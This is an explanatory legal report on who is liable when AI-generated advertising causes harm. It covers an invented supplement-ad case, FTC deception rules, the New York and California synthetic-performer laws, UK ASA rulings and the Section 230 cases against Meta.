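# Who is responsible when AI-generated content causes harm: developers, resellers, application builders, advertisers and distributors

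## Who takes part in making and spreading AI-generated content?

Generative AI models produce text, images, audio and video on request, and businesses use them to write product descriptions, advertisements and customer emails. Some of that content is false or imitates a real person, and some of it harms people. Liability for AI-generated content is the area of law that determines who must pay for such harm and who must change their practices to prevent it. Lawmakers and courts wrote most of the rules before the technology existed, for advertisers, publishers, toolmakers and manufacturers. AI companies resemble each of these in some ways.

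Responsibility is hard to assign mainly because several companies usually handle the content before the public sees it. A model developer trains a general-purpose model. A reseller buys access to the model and sells it on. An application builder uses the model to make a product, such as an app that writes advertisements. An ad buyer uses the product, often through an agency, and a distributor such as a social network or a broadcaster carries the result to the public. People who study the industry call this a supply chain, in which "upstream" means closer to the making of the model and "downstream" means closer to the person who sees the content.

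### An invented example

Suppose a company sells a supplement capsule for heart health and hires a small agency to advertise it. The agency types a short brief into an ad-writing app, giving the capsule's name, price and ingredients but mentioning no research. The app adds its own instructions and sends everything to a model through a reseller. The model's text cites a made-up 12-week clinical trial in which the capsule lowered blood pressure as well as prescription drugs did.

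The app's automatic check covers only length, tone and banned words, so it passes the text. An account manager at the agency approves the ad and uploads it to a social network with the network's AI writing option switched on. The network's AI writes a new headline, "Clinically proven: as good as your blood pressure pills", and the network shows the ad to older users. One of them buys the capsules, stops taking a prescribed medicine and has a stroke.

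No one involved here intended to lie about a trial. The sentence that caused the most harm, which invited readers to compare the capsule with their own pills, was not in anyone's brief.

### What each party controls, sees and earns

| Party | Controls | Can see | Earns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, built-in refusals, terms of use | Requests to its own service; often little of what passes through a reseller | Usage fees, subscriptions, a share of resellers' sales |
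| Reseller | Who gets access, logging, abuse checks | The traffic, as far as its settings and contracts allow | A cut of each sale |
| Application builder | Hidden instructions, templates, checks on the output | The customer's brief and the model's answer | Subscriptions or fees |
| Agency | The brief it types in, the choice of tools, approval of drafts | The client's material and the drafts | Fees or commission |
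| Ad buyer | The product, the budget, the final say | Whether a claim about the product is true | Sales of the product |
| Distributor | Whether the ad runs, who sees it, any rewriting by its own AI | The final ad, the audience, clicks and complaints | Payment for showing the ad |

Several of these cells depend on settings that outsiders never see. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, resells other companies' models through a service named Bedrock. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* says that it does not share customers' inputs or outputs with the developers. But AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting that lets Bedrock keep that data and share it with the developer, and customers must accept this setting to use certain models. So the developer in the supplement case may or may not have a copy of the invented trial. AWS also runs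 automated abuse detection, but its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* makes the customer responsible for whatever the service generates. An ad for a heart capsule probably looks like ordinary business to such a detector. Resellers without the developer's permission add more uncertainty, since they may swap in a different model without telling customers.

The reseller and the developer both earn from the same request, but developers count that revenue differently. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), Anthropic records the full value of sales through its cloud partners and books the partners' cuts as expenses, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales through partners such as Microsoft. A rule that tied liability to revenue would have to specify which method to use.

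Application builders have more influence over the output than their place in the middle suggests. They write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the customer's request. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers and application builders each add such instructions without seeing the other's, while the person typing the request sees neither. It also reports an experiment that placed the same information about a person in either the system prompt or the user's message, across six commercial models and 50 demographic groups. All six models gave more biased descriptions of the groups when the information was in the system prompt. The experiment measured bias, so it doesn't show how often hidden instructions lead to false advertising claims, but it does show that a builder can change the output with words its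 customers never read. If the ad-writing app always told the model to "include a persuasive proof point", that instruction would largely explain the trial.

The builder also decides what to check. Adobe sells a tool that writes ads for Meta's platforms, and its *Meta experiences* describes the steps in order: main text, calls to action, headlines, text on the image, and a brand validation and content check for each version. Such a check can catch a forbidden word or an off-brand phrase, but to catch an invented trial it would need evidence about the product. The supplement company has that evidence and the app does not, so the company could have caught the error by reading the draft and asking which trial it referred to.

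The distributor may now also write the ads it carries. Meta's *Get Started with the Generative AI Features on Marketing API* describes a feature that generates new versions of an ad's text from the advertiser's original, its earlier ads or its business page. The advertiser has to opt in and is responsible for previewing the results, and Meta gives no warranty of their accuracy. When an advertiser's software creates an ad with the feature on, the ad stays paused by default until someone activates it. In Meta's sample, "Buy some cool LED TV at cheap price" becomes "Get your dream LED TV at an unbeatable price!" That change is harmless, but it replaces a loose opinion, "cheap," with something close to a claim about every competitor's prices. The supplement headline changes in a similar way, with far more at stake.

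Meta can also vary the ad each person sees. Its *Advantage+ Creative* describes a system that makes several versions of an ad and shows each account the one it is most likely to respond to, so two buyers of the same capsule could have read different ads. The system may also move supplied text between the headline, main text and description if the advertiser consents, according to Meta's *Get Started with Advantage+ Creative*.

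Control and knowledge therefore lie with different parties, and the harm may come from how their contributions combine. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), a paper on regulating firms that use AI, makes this point about supply chains generally. Knowledge of risks tends to stay inside each company, probably for reasons of commercial confidentiality, and some risks arise only when several companies' technologies interact. The paper proposes allocating responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm. These criteria are sensible, but they can point to different companies. In the example, the supplement company had the knowledge, the network chose the final words, and the model generated the false claim.

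### Real chains are networks

The chain of six companies is a simplification, because one firm can hold several of the roles. Meta holds at least three, since it develops models, builds advertising tools and distributes the ads. MediaPost's *Meta Adding 'Reasoning' Image-Generator To Ad Suite* (2026) reported in July that Meta planned to build its own image model, Muse Image, into those tools. In June, *Meta launches advanced AI ad features* (Hutchinson, 2026) described a new tool, open at first to selected advertisers, that learns which of a brand's ads perform well, generates new ones and tests them. With tools like these, the supplement company could skip the agency, the app and the reseller, which would cut the chain from six parties to two. Meta also supplies other builders. *Implementing generative AI API features for ads creative* (Meta, 2024) invited agencies and business partners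 to use Meta's generators inside their own platforms.

The largest attempt to chart these relationships is *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* by Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, published in November 2026. They started with 36 developers of large models, including OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Mistral. They searched Google for each developer's deals and partnerships, month by month from November 2022, and collected the pages. They then used a language model to extract every relationship between two organisations that a page described, such as one company supplying a model to another or investing in it. By October 2026 they had more than 13,000 documents and about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after dropping those that appeared only once or twice.

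The resulting map has loops, so in places no company is clearly upstream of another. ByteDance, for example, develops its own models and distributes content through TikTok, but it also appears as a reseller's client, having accessed OpenAI's models through a Microsoft Azure licence. The best-connected tenth of companies account for about 80% of all recorded ties. These figures count reported relationships, not sales, so they are only a rough guide to market power.

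Cen and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen relationships from the map by hand. Forty-five were right on every point, four had sources they could no longer check, and one gave the wrong status for a real deal. The recorded relationships are therefore mostly accurate, but the map's omissions are a bigger problem. The searches ran in English from a San Francisco location and found only public documents, so private contracts are missing. About four-fifths of the recorded relationships rest on a single document. Coverage is densest around the big developers. The least is known about small agencies, ad-writing apps and supplement sellers, where a good deal of harmful advertising presumably starts.

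### Who gets hurt

The same ad can have quite different victims. Thousands of people may each buy a bottle of capsules that do nothing. Each loses only the price of the bottle, so few would sue alone. Often a regulator has to act for them, or someone has to bring a group action.

If the invented trial had named a real cardiologist as its lead researcher, that doctor's reputation could suffer even though they had bought nothing and agreed to no company's terms of service. People whom AI content impersonates or defames are usually in this position. They look to defamation law or to rights over their own name, face and voice.

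The person who had the stroke has by far the largest loss. They also have the hardest case, because so much happened between the model's output and the stroke, and they never used an AI tool. In other cases the injured person is the AI's user, such as someone who follows a chatbot's medical advice, and has at least dealt directly with the company that runs the chatbot.

### The basic legal ideas

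Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that injures someone to whom the careless party owed that care. A court would probably expect a sensible agency to ask for the study behind a clinical claim it has never seen before. Strict liability applies however careful the party was. Under the law on defective products, the best-known example, an injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the injury. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that this law makes every party in the chain of sale liable to the victim and leaves them to sort out who ultimately pays. Whether AI-written text counts as a product is disputed.

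Secondary liability is liability for helping or enabling another party's wrong. The details vary, but courts generally require more than help alone. They look for knowledge of the wrong, encouragement, or control over the wrongdoer combined with profit. An app builder that sold the same tool to ten thousand honest businesses is in a much better position than one that advertised "clinical proof in seconds".

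To prove causation, the injured person must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, and that the connection is close enough for the law to count it. The second requirement depends mostly on whether the harm was foreseeable, and this is where upstream companies have their best defence. Wang and colleagues point out that the developer of a general-purpose model cannot predict most of its uses, and that the law has been reluctant to blame the makers of general tools. Nobody, for example, holds telephone makers liable for crimes that people plan by phone. But they do not conclude that developers should escape liability, because developers keep control over the systems they release and there are only a few of them. In the supplement case, the defendants would all stress that the buyer chose to stop the medicine. The buyer's lawyers would reply that a headline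 comparing the capsule with "your blood pressure pills" makes that choice easy to foresee. That argument is strong against the network and the agency, but weaker against a developer that had never heard of the capsule.

Joint and several liability lets the victim collect the whole loss from any one of the responsible parties. Suppose a court finds the supplement company and the social network both liable, and the supplement company has no money. The network must then pay everything and may never recover the company's share. Without the rule, the person who had the stroke would bear that share. An indemnity, which is a contractual promise to cover another party's legal losses, moves money between companies afterward but doesn't reduce the victim's claim, because the victim never signed the contract.

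Besides liability after harm, lawmakers can impose duties in advance, such as an obligation to label AI-generated images. A company can breach such a duty even if nobody is hurt. The EU's AI Act largely takes this approach, with separate duties for the different roles in the chain. Advance duties make most sense where a remedy after the harm would come too late, as Wang and colleagues argue is true of the gravest AI risks. They do less for someone already injured, because a fine normally goes to the state, though in many courts a breach helps to prove negligence.

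## Who answers for a misleading advertisement made with AI?

Under advertising law, the company whose product is advertised is the first to answer for a misleading ad. In the United States, the main federal rule is a ban on deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. The ban applies whether a copywriter or a language model wrote the ad.

### Evidence before the ad runs

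Under the FTC's policy statement on deception, an ad is deceptive if it contains a claim or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and that matters to their decision to buy. The FTC attached the statement to its 1984 decision in *Cliffdale Associates*, a case about a device that supposedly saved fuel. According to MLMLegal's *MLM Law Library*, a legal guide for direct sellers, the FTC doesn't have to prove that the ad injured anyone. Intent is not part of the test either, so a company that believed its false ad was true has still broken the law.

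Advertisers must also have a reasonable basis for their factual claims, a rule that lawyers call substantiation and that goes back to *Pfizer* (1972), a case about a sunburn treatment. The FTC's policy statement on substantiation requires both advertisers and ad agencies to "have a reasonable basis for advertising claims before they are disseminated". If an ad cites a particular kind of proof, such as a clinical trial, the advertiser must have at least that proof.

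Requiring advertisers to substantiate their claims works well for AI-written ads, because a model can produce a precise claim with no evidence behind it. The FTC could need months and expert witnesses to prove that a heart capsule does not lower blood pressure, but it can request the trial behind the claim by letter. A company that published an invented trial would be unable to provide it.

### When the agency is liable too

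The FTC advises businesses that advertising agencies, website designers and catalogue marketers may be liable if they helped to prepare or distribute a deceptive ad or knew about the deceptive claims. In judging an agency, the FTC considers how far the agency took part in preparing the ad and whether it "knew or should have known" that the claims were false. Agencies must review the evidence for the claims themselves and "may not simply rely on an advertiser's assurance" that it exists.

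The words "should have known" matter most when an agency uses AI. An agency that pastes a model's text into an ad without reading it closely does not know about a false claim in it, but can still be liable if a careful agency would have noticed it.

In the best-known recent case against an agency, Marketing Architects settled with the FTC and the state of Maine over its ads for AF Plus, a weight-loss product. It paid $2 million, a record for such a case. According to TMCA's *Ad Agency Liability*, the size of the payment partly reflected the agency's history. The FTC had already brought a complaint over the agency's work for another client, and the agency knew that the AF Plus claims were misleading. It had also disguised ads as news reports. The case shows that the FTC will pursue an agency as well as its client, but it gives little guidance on how much checking is enough for an honest agency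 that missed an AI tool's mistake.

### Endorsers, real and invented

The FTC's Endorsement Guides, revised in 2023, cover people who recommend products in ads. Endorsers may be liable for claims they knew or should have known were deceptive, for pretending to have used a product, or for hiding that the advertiser paid them. The advertiser is also liable for misleading claims its endorsers make on its behalf. The FTC's published answers to questions about the Guides offer no safe harbour, so liability depends on the facts of each case.

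Using an AI-generated endorser removes a person who might object to a misleading script. A real cardiologist given a script about a 12-week trial might well ask to see the study, because they would have a professional reputation and some legal exposure to worry about. The 2023 revision of the FTC's Endorsement Guides covers endorsers who only appear to be real people, and a separate FTC rule has banned testimonials from non-existent customers since October 2024. Nobody can sue an invented endorser, so these rules leave the advertiser and the agency to answer for it.

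### New York's synthetic performer law

Federal law prohibits misleading ads. New York has added a disclosure duty that applies even if every word of the ad is true. The duty applies when an ad includes a synthetic performer, according to the law firm Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on December 11, 2025, according to Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026), and it took effect on June 9, 2026.

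The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) defines a synthetic performer as a digital figure, made or altered with generative AI or a software algorithm, that is meant to look like a human performer but not like any identifiable one. The definition covers an AI-generated woman modelling a coat but not an AI copy of a famous actress, which falls under the state's older rights over a person's name and likeness.

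The duty to disclose falls on anyone who deals in a product or service and produces or creates an ad for it. That plainly covers a supplement company. An advertising agency is a harder case because it doesn't deal in the supplements. But an older part of the same section counts a company's agents among the "persons" it regulates, so the state could argue that an agency is covered when it makes an ad for a client. Model developers, resellers and application builders have no duty under the law except in ads for their own products, so a company that sells synthetic actors to advertisers doesn't have to disclose them to the advertisers' customers.

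The advertiser must also have "actual knowledge" that the performer is synthetic. Carelessness does not meet that standard on its face.

An advertiser that knows its ad contains a synthetic performer must disclose this conspicuously, but the law prescribes no wording. *NY “Synthetic Performer” Law Goes into Effect* (Mon, 2026) lists questions that advertisers were asking the day before the law took effect, including whether a synthetic extra in a crowd or a synthetic hand wearing a watch counts. The text excludes neither, and many companies planned to label both.

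The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law does not specify whether a campaign with 50 versions of an ad counts as one violation or 50, which matters more to a large advertiser than the amounts. It also does not expressly let consumers sue, so enforcement will probably fall to the attorney general or another state body, as McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law* suggests.

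The law exempts radio and other audio ads, ads that use AI only to translate a human performer's speech, and ads for films, games and similar works that use the synthetic performer in the same way as the work itself. It also exempts any medium that publishes an offending ad, including newspapers, television, streaming services and billboards. It does not change the federal immunity of online platforms.

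This exemption makes sense for a billboard owner, but less sense for a social network whose own software can alter the ad. Suppose the network's AI adds a synthetic customer to one version of an ad, and the advertiser never sees that version. The advertiser has no actual knowledge of the synthetic customer, and the network will rely on the exemption for media. It's quite possible that nobody would have to label the ad.

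### California drops the knowledge condition

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 1050 into law on September 16, 2026. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA sponsored the bill and helped write it, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new law to protect workers* (2026). The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1050* (2026), sets no start date, so the law should take effect on January 1, 2027, the state's default date.

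Protecting jobs was a large part of the motive for the law, which helps to explain why it requires a label on ads that mislead nobody about the product. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026) opens with Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" whose creator compared her to Scarlett Johansson. It quotes the bill's sponsor in the Senate on the threat to the state's entertainment workers as well as on the deception of consumers.

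SB 1050 makes it unlawful for any person to create an ad that prominently includes a synthetic performer, and to cause its publication, without a clear disclosure. The final text has no actual-knowledge requirement, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff had noted of the pending bill, so an advertiser can break the law without knowing that the performer is synthetic. The advertiser might still have a defence, because SB 1050 works through California's general false advertising statute, which covers claims that a business knew, or with reasonable care should have known, were misleading. Courts may have to decide whether the same standard applies to a missing label.

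"Any person" is also broader than New York's wording. It easily covers an agency that makes and places an ad, but usually not the maker of the AI tool, because the toolmaker does not get the ad published.

California's law is narrower or clearer in other respects. A performer is prominent if it demonstrates the product in the foreground, delivers the sales message, or illustrates or reacts to that message. A person in a background crowd therefore normally needs no label, but a hand modelling a watch probably does. The law is broader in covering synthetic voices, which New York exempts in audio ads. The label must say roughly that the performance includes a synthetic performer or that "no human performer is depicted". Jablon and Malouf (2026), in *New York Started It. California Looks To Be Next*, warn companies not to assume that complying with one state's law will satisfy the other's.

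Companies that carry ads have no duty to look for violations. Their duty to act begins when they are served with a court order that finds an ad unlawful or bars its creator from publishing it. They must then take the ad down as soon as is commercially reasonable and technically feasible, and stop accepting payment for it.

The bigger practical difference is that private parties who have lost money or property can sue in California under the unfair competition law. They can win refunds and court orders but not compensation for an injury. A seller with many customers still has more to fear from a group refund claim than from a $1,000 penalty.

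In a letter to legislators, TechNet (2026), a technology industry group, and its allies objected that the bill would require labels on ads "that deceive no one", allow private lawsuits and give companies no chance to correct a mistake first. They also thanked the legislature for limiting the liability of companies that distribute ads. According to MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026), the advertising industry argued that the law places "severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech".

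The complaint about correcting mistakes is the strongest of these, since a law with no knowledge requirement will catch some honest errors. The speech argument is harder to judge. US courts are generally more willing to let states require short factual disclosures in advertising than restrict what advertisers say, which is why the legislature called the label a "purely factual commercial disclosure". But the courts have mostly justified such disclosures as a way to prevent deception, and an ad that shows a coat on a synthetic model may not mislead anyone about the coat.

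### The UK reaches the same party without an AI rule

Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) is an industry-funded body that enforces advertising codes. The codes contain no rules specific to AI and apply no matter how an ad was made, according to the ASA's *Disclosure of AI in Advertising*.

A Facebook ad in November 2024 claimed that Henry, who had made leather boots by hand for more than 30 years, was closing his workshop and selling everything at up to 80% off. It showed a man at his workbench and a newspaper with the headline "Henry's final farewell". The images of the man appeared to be AI-generated, the newspaper was fictitious, and the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) understood that Henry did not exist. The seller did not reply when the ASA asked why its website gave no address and requested evidence that Henry made the boots, that the shop was closing and that the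 promised lifetime guarantee was real.

The ASA upheld all four points in April 2025. The claims failed because nobody produced evidence for them. The use of AI didn't decide the outcome, and the claims would also have failed if the ads had used a photograph of a hired actor. Osborne Clarke (2025), a law firm, reasonably read the ruling as a sign that the ASA is watching AI in advertising. The ASA, which has no power to fine, ordered that the ads not appear again and passed the case to a compliance team.

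In March 2026, the ASA upheld 22 complaints about a Meta ad for a robot-dog toy, according to Wiggin's *AI robotic dog ad ruled misleading*. The ad showed the toy in very lifelike scenes, and a voiceover promised that it behaved "exactly like a real puppy". A label reading "AI-generated" would not have fixed the problem, because buyers would still have had a false idea of the toy they would receive.

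### Should the ad buyer answer first?

The usual argument for this rule is that the ad buyer chooses the claim, profits from it and can check it. The ability to check is the strongest of these reasons. The supplement company can easily tell that it never ran a 12-week trial, but to know the same thing, the model developer would need reliable facts about every product that anyone might ask its model to describe. The profit argument is weaker on its own, because the network, the agency and the software companies all earn something from the ad.

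Advertisers have lost several British rulings after arguing that they could not see inside the tool. Booking.com ran a search ad for a Sheffield hotel "From £28", argued that Google had selected the date and price, and pointed to seven bookings at that price. According to Gordons' *ASA Upholds Complaint Against Hotel Booking Site*, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) ruled against Booking.com because it could not show that a large proportion of the rooms cost £28, and because it was responsible for giving Google accurate prices. Hotel Management Network's *Hilton ads ruled misleading by UK advertising watchdog* reported that Hilton blamed a technical error for its own "From" prices and lost for a similar reason, because it could not provide figures comparing the number of rooms at the advertised prices with the number at other rates.

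These rulings seem right to the extent that the missing facts were about the advertisers' own rooms, which neither company needed to understand Google's software to count. The same reasoning applies to images that an advertiser can look at. In a case against Stripe & Stare, the ASA objected to a sexualised picture in an ad that Google's automated tools had produced, and held the advertiser "primarily responsible", according to the ASA's *AI and Deepfakes*.

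The Golden Vape case shows a limit to the reasoning for holding advertisers responsible. The company told the ASA that it had never run or approved any advertising on Google or anywhere else. A third-party shopping site had automatically generated an ad from the company's eBay listing for a nicotine product. The ASA still held Golden Vape responsible, according to RPC's *ASA rules against brand for an ad it had never seen*. A company can't check an ad it doesn't know about, and the shopping site could have screened out nicotine products much more easily. The result is tolerable when the penalty is a published ruling, but it would be much harder to defend if Golden Vape had to pay for someone's medical care.

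The opposite objection is that a knowledge condition like New York's rewards advertisers for not asking. An advertiser that leaves casting to an agency and never inquires has no actual knowledge of its own. Under ordinary agency law, however, a client is often treated as knowing what its agent learns on the job, and courts in some fields treat deliberately avoiding a fact as knowing it. An advertiser that bought a stock clip and never thought about whether the performer was AI-generated would probably still escape liability.

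There is reason to be more lenient with advertisers about synthetic faces than about product claims, because a company knows its own product but often can't tell by looking whether a face is real. It can find out by emailing the agency, though, and Jablon and Malouf advise companies to do roughly that, by keeping a searchable inventory of synthetic material and writing disclosure promises into their contracts with suppliers. A "should have known" standard, like the one the FTC already applies to agencies, would protect an advertiser whose supplier lied but still hold liable one that never asked. It is a better fit than New York's rule, and fairer than California's if the courts read California's as allowing no defence.

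Neither standard helps when the ad buyer cannot be found. Henry's Boots did not answer letters or give an address. The ASA named "Person(s) unknown" in its ruling, while Facebook, which carried the paid ad, had some record of an account and a payment.

### The supplement company and its agency

In the supplement case the company has almost no defence under federal advertising law. Its ad cited a trial that never took place, so the company had no reasonable basis for the claim. It doesn't matter that a model wrote the sentence or that the company meant no harm. The company might argue that it never wrote or saw the headline that the network's AI added. That argument is stronger but would probably fail, because the agency had switched the feature on while working for the company, and the headline made a claim about the company's own product.

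The agency is nearly as exposed to liability. It wrote the brief, approved the text and uploaded the ad, so it clearly took part. It did not know that the trial was invented, but its brief mentioned no research, and the text it got back cited a clinical trial with results comparable to those of prescription drugs. Any careful account manager would have asked where the trial came from. The client had not assured the agency that the claim was true, and such an assurance would not have been enough anyway.

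Neither state's synthetic performer law applies, because the ad contains only text. Suppose the agency had added an AI-generated cardiologist to present the trial. New York's law would require the company to label the ad if it knew that the doctor was synthetic. California's law would require both the company and the agency to label it whether or not they knew, subject to whatever defence the courts allow. California's legislature also considered SB 1146, a bill aimed at AI-generated health care providers in ads for health products. According to CalMatters' *SB 1146* (2026), a committee held the bill on August 13, and the session ended that month without its passage. A label would tell the buyer only that the doctor was not real, and the ad would still present the false trial.

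The buyer who had the stroke cannot sue under the federal ban, because only the FTC can enforce it. They would need a claim such as negligence, and would cite the missing evidence to show that the company and the agency were careless. If the small agency and the one-product supplement company could not pay for a lifetime of care, the buyer's lawyers would seek compensation from the network, which had more money than both and whose software wrote the headline.

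## When does a platform answer for content its own AI helped to write?

Anyone who sues a social network in the United States over an ad it carried must first overcome Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Congress passed the law in 1996, a year after a New York court held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Legislators wanted to let websites remove bad material without becoming liable for everything they missed. The law therefore bars courts from treating a website as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided.

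That rule is easy to apply when users write the content and websites only carry it. It is harder to apply in the supplement case, where the agency uploaded the ad but the network's software wrote the headline.

### The material contribution test

Section 230 protects a website only for information from another "information content provider". The law defines that term as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information, so a website and its user can both be providers of the same post. "Development" is hard to interpret because almost anything a website does with a post, including arranging and recommending it, develops it in some sense.

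The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, adopted a narrower meaning in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), under which a website loses its protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content illegal. Roommates.com had required people looking for housing to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to filter listings. The court denied the site protection for those questions but not for what users wrote in a blank text box.

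The judges also gave an example that fits AI editing well. A website keeps its protection if it corrects the spelling of a defamatory post, but loses it if it deletes the word "not" from a sentence saying that a man did not steal a painting, because that edit creates the libel. Protection depends on whether the edit is connected to the illegality, not on the size of the edit.

Courts applied this thinking to fraudulent ads for years, and platforms usually won. In *Goddard v. Google* (2009), a woman sued over ads for mobile phone services that had charged her without permission. She argued that Google's keyword tool had encouraged the fraud by suggesting phrases such as "free ringtone" to advertisers. The court dismissed her suit because advertisers were free to ignore the suggestions. The law professor Eric Goldman told American Banker, for *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*,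 that courts have widely followed that approach since. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers who have written about the Meta cases, explain that a tool is neutral if it works the same way for honest and dishonest advertisers, because the fraudster chooses the lie that the platform spreads. This holds even if the company knows that some customers misuse the tool.

### Two stock frauds, one judge

On March 24, 2026, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled on *Bouck v. Meta* and *Suddeth v. Meta*. Each suit arose from a pump-and-dump scheme, in which fraudsters buy up a cheap stock, persuade others to buy it, and then sell their own shares once the price rises. Ads on Facebook and Instagram used the names and faces of financial professionals to draw people into WhatsApp groups, where fake advisers recommended a Chinese penny stock.

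The *Bouck* plaintiffs had bought shares in China Liberal Education Holdings. One ad, from an account named "AI Investment", showed Savita Subramanian, a senior strategist at Bank of America, and promised returns of 30 to 40% a day. Nothing suggests that she was connected with it. According to the *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Jurisdiction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the stock rose from $5.32 to $7.90 in eight days of January 2025, then fell to 15 cents when the market learned how many shares were about to go on sale. The scammers' partners had secretly acquired 240 million of them. The plaintiffs put their losses at more than $300 million.

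They argued that Meta had helped to write the ads through three of its advertising tools. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* reprints the judge's description of each:

- Flexible Format selects images and other content from what the advertiser supplies, and chooses the layout and where the ad appears.
- Dynamic Creative mixes the supplied pictures, text and buttons into different versions for different viewers.
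- Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to write new versions of the text, change image backgrounds and add buttons, such as one for joining a WhatsApp group.

The plaintiffs said that the scammers had used these tools to run at least 86 variations of ads featuring Subramanian.

Only Advantage+ Creative writes anything new, and the ruling depended mostly on it. Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had supplied the offending content. Seeborg cited a test by a Reuters journalist, who had asked the tool for an ad about "making 10% weekly returns". The tool produced ads with that phrase and others that invited people to "start earning steady weekly income with our proven system", which the journalist had not written. Seeborg thought the scammers might have inspired such language, but that it was "still the creation of Meta". Section 230 therefore didn't defeat the claims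 at that stage.

He was following *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), a decision from the same district. A prominent businessman had sued over ads in which scammers impersonated him to promote cryptocurrency. The court let the case continue because the parties disagreed about how much Meta's tools determined what the finished ads looked like.

The Reuters example supports Seeborg well, because "proven system" is a new false claim, much like the deleted "not". The other variations support him less well. Some of the 86 may have differed only in their background or button, and a new background doesn't make a fraudulent promise any more false. Applied strictly, the *Roommates* test would require a court to determine which false words in the ads came from the tool. Seeborg said more broadly that "literally generating" the images and text was enough. In his blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative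 AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, Eric Goldman writes that Section 230 may have little application to generative AI whenever a model produces something new instead of repeating what a user or a source supplied.

The plaintiffs in *Suddeth* were professionals whom scammers had impersonated in ads. The scammers used the name and photograph of John Suddeth, a Florida investment adviser, along with invented quotations, to promote Pheton Holdings, a company that lost about 90% of its market value in minutes on July 29, 2025. The plaintiffs argued that Meta had "developed" the false message by amplifying it with its targeting software. They did not claim that Meta had helped to make the ads.

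Seeborg dismissed that claim in *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), relying on two Ninth Circuit decisions. In *Dyroff* (2019), a mother sued a website whose features had helped her son buy the drugs that killed him. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), the plaintiff blamed a dating app for matching an underage boy with men who assaulted him. The Ninth Circuit protected both companies because their features were neutral tools for other people's communications. Seeborg found that Meta's targeting had likewise only facilitated the scammers' lie.

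The distinction between writing and amplifying makes sense under the material contribution test, because targeting can greatly increase the harm an ad does but does not make the ad false. The person who had the stroke could therefore probably sue the network over its headline but not over its choice to show the ad to older users, though that choice may have mattered just as much.

The two cases may also have differed more in what the plaintiffs knew than in what Meta did. A person who finds their face in a fraudulent ad sees only the finished ad and can't tell whether the picture and headline came from the scammer's own software or from Meta's. The *Suddeth* plaintiffs complained that only Meta had the full facts, but they also alleged that the scammers had uploaded the false material themselves, which left little room to argue that Meta had written it. Section 230 is a defence, so Meta has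 to show that it applies, but a plaintiff who admits all the necessary facts can lose before seeing any of Meta's records.

### Can a company know what its software reviewed?

A platform that loses Section 230 protection is liable only if the plaintiffs prove an ordinary legal claim. The *Bouck* plaintiffs accused Meta of aiding and abetting fraud. In California, they would have to prove that Meta knew of the specific fraud, not just that scams were common on its platform, and that it gave substantial assistance.

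The plaintiffs argued that Meta had seen these ads because it reviews ads before running them. Meta replied that its review relies heavily on automated systems, which may miss violations. Seeborg called this reply "confounding" and wrote that Meta's choice to have software look first did not let it claim ignorance. He accepted that passing a routine review would not normally prove knowledge of a fraud, but he thought these ads were so ridiculous that a jury could infer it. He added that Meta might have known even earlier, when a scammer asked its AI tool for an ad combining a celebrity, a secret chat group and enormous returns.

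Goldman's main criticism is that Judge Seeborg skipped the hard question of when a machine "knows" something. If Seeborg meant that Meta had deliberately avoided knowing by handing the review to software, Goldman thinks that also needed an argument. Automated screening is now normal, and much of it involves no human. In *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, the law professor Rebecca Tushnet objects that the ruling penalises Meta for having automated review instead of no review. She also sees a problem for the plaintiffs, because fraud victims normally have to show that they reasonably relied on the lie, which is hard to do if the ad was obviously absurd.

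Tushnet is right about the incentive, since a platform that checked nothing could more easily claim ignorance. But Meta's position also creates a bad incentive, because a company could replace its human reviewers with software and lose the knowledge they would have had. Negligence law handles this more easily than aiding and abetting does, because a court can ask whether Meta's review was reasonable, given how obvious the scam was and how well such software works, without deciding what a program knows.

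Seeborg did let claims for negligence and unjust enrichment proceed. The negligence claim also faced the economic loss rule, which generally prevents people from recovering purely financial losses in negligence. Seeborg reasoned that the rule did not apply because Meta's contract with its users did not cover the conduct at issue. The Volokh Conspiracy argues that this was wrong because the California Supreme Court applied the rule in 2019 to parties that had no contract with each other.

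### Creating an ad or helping its creator

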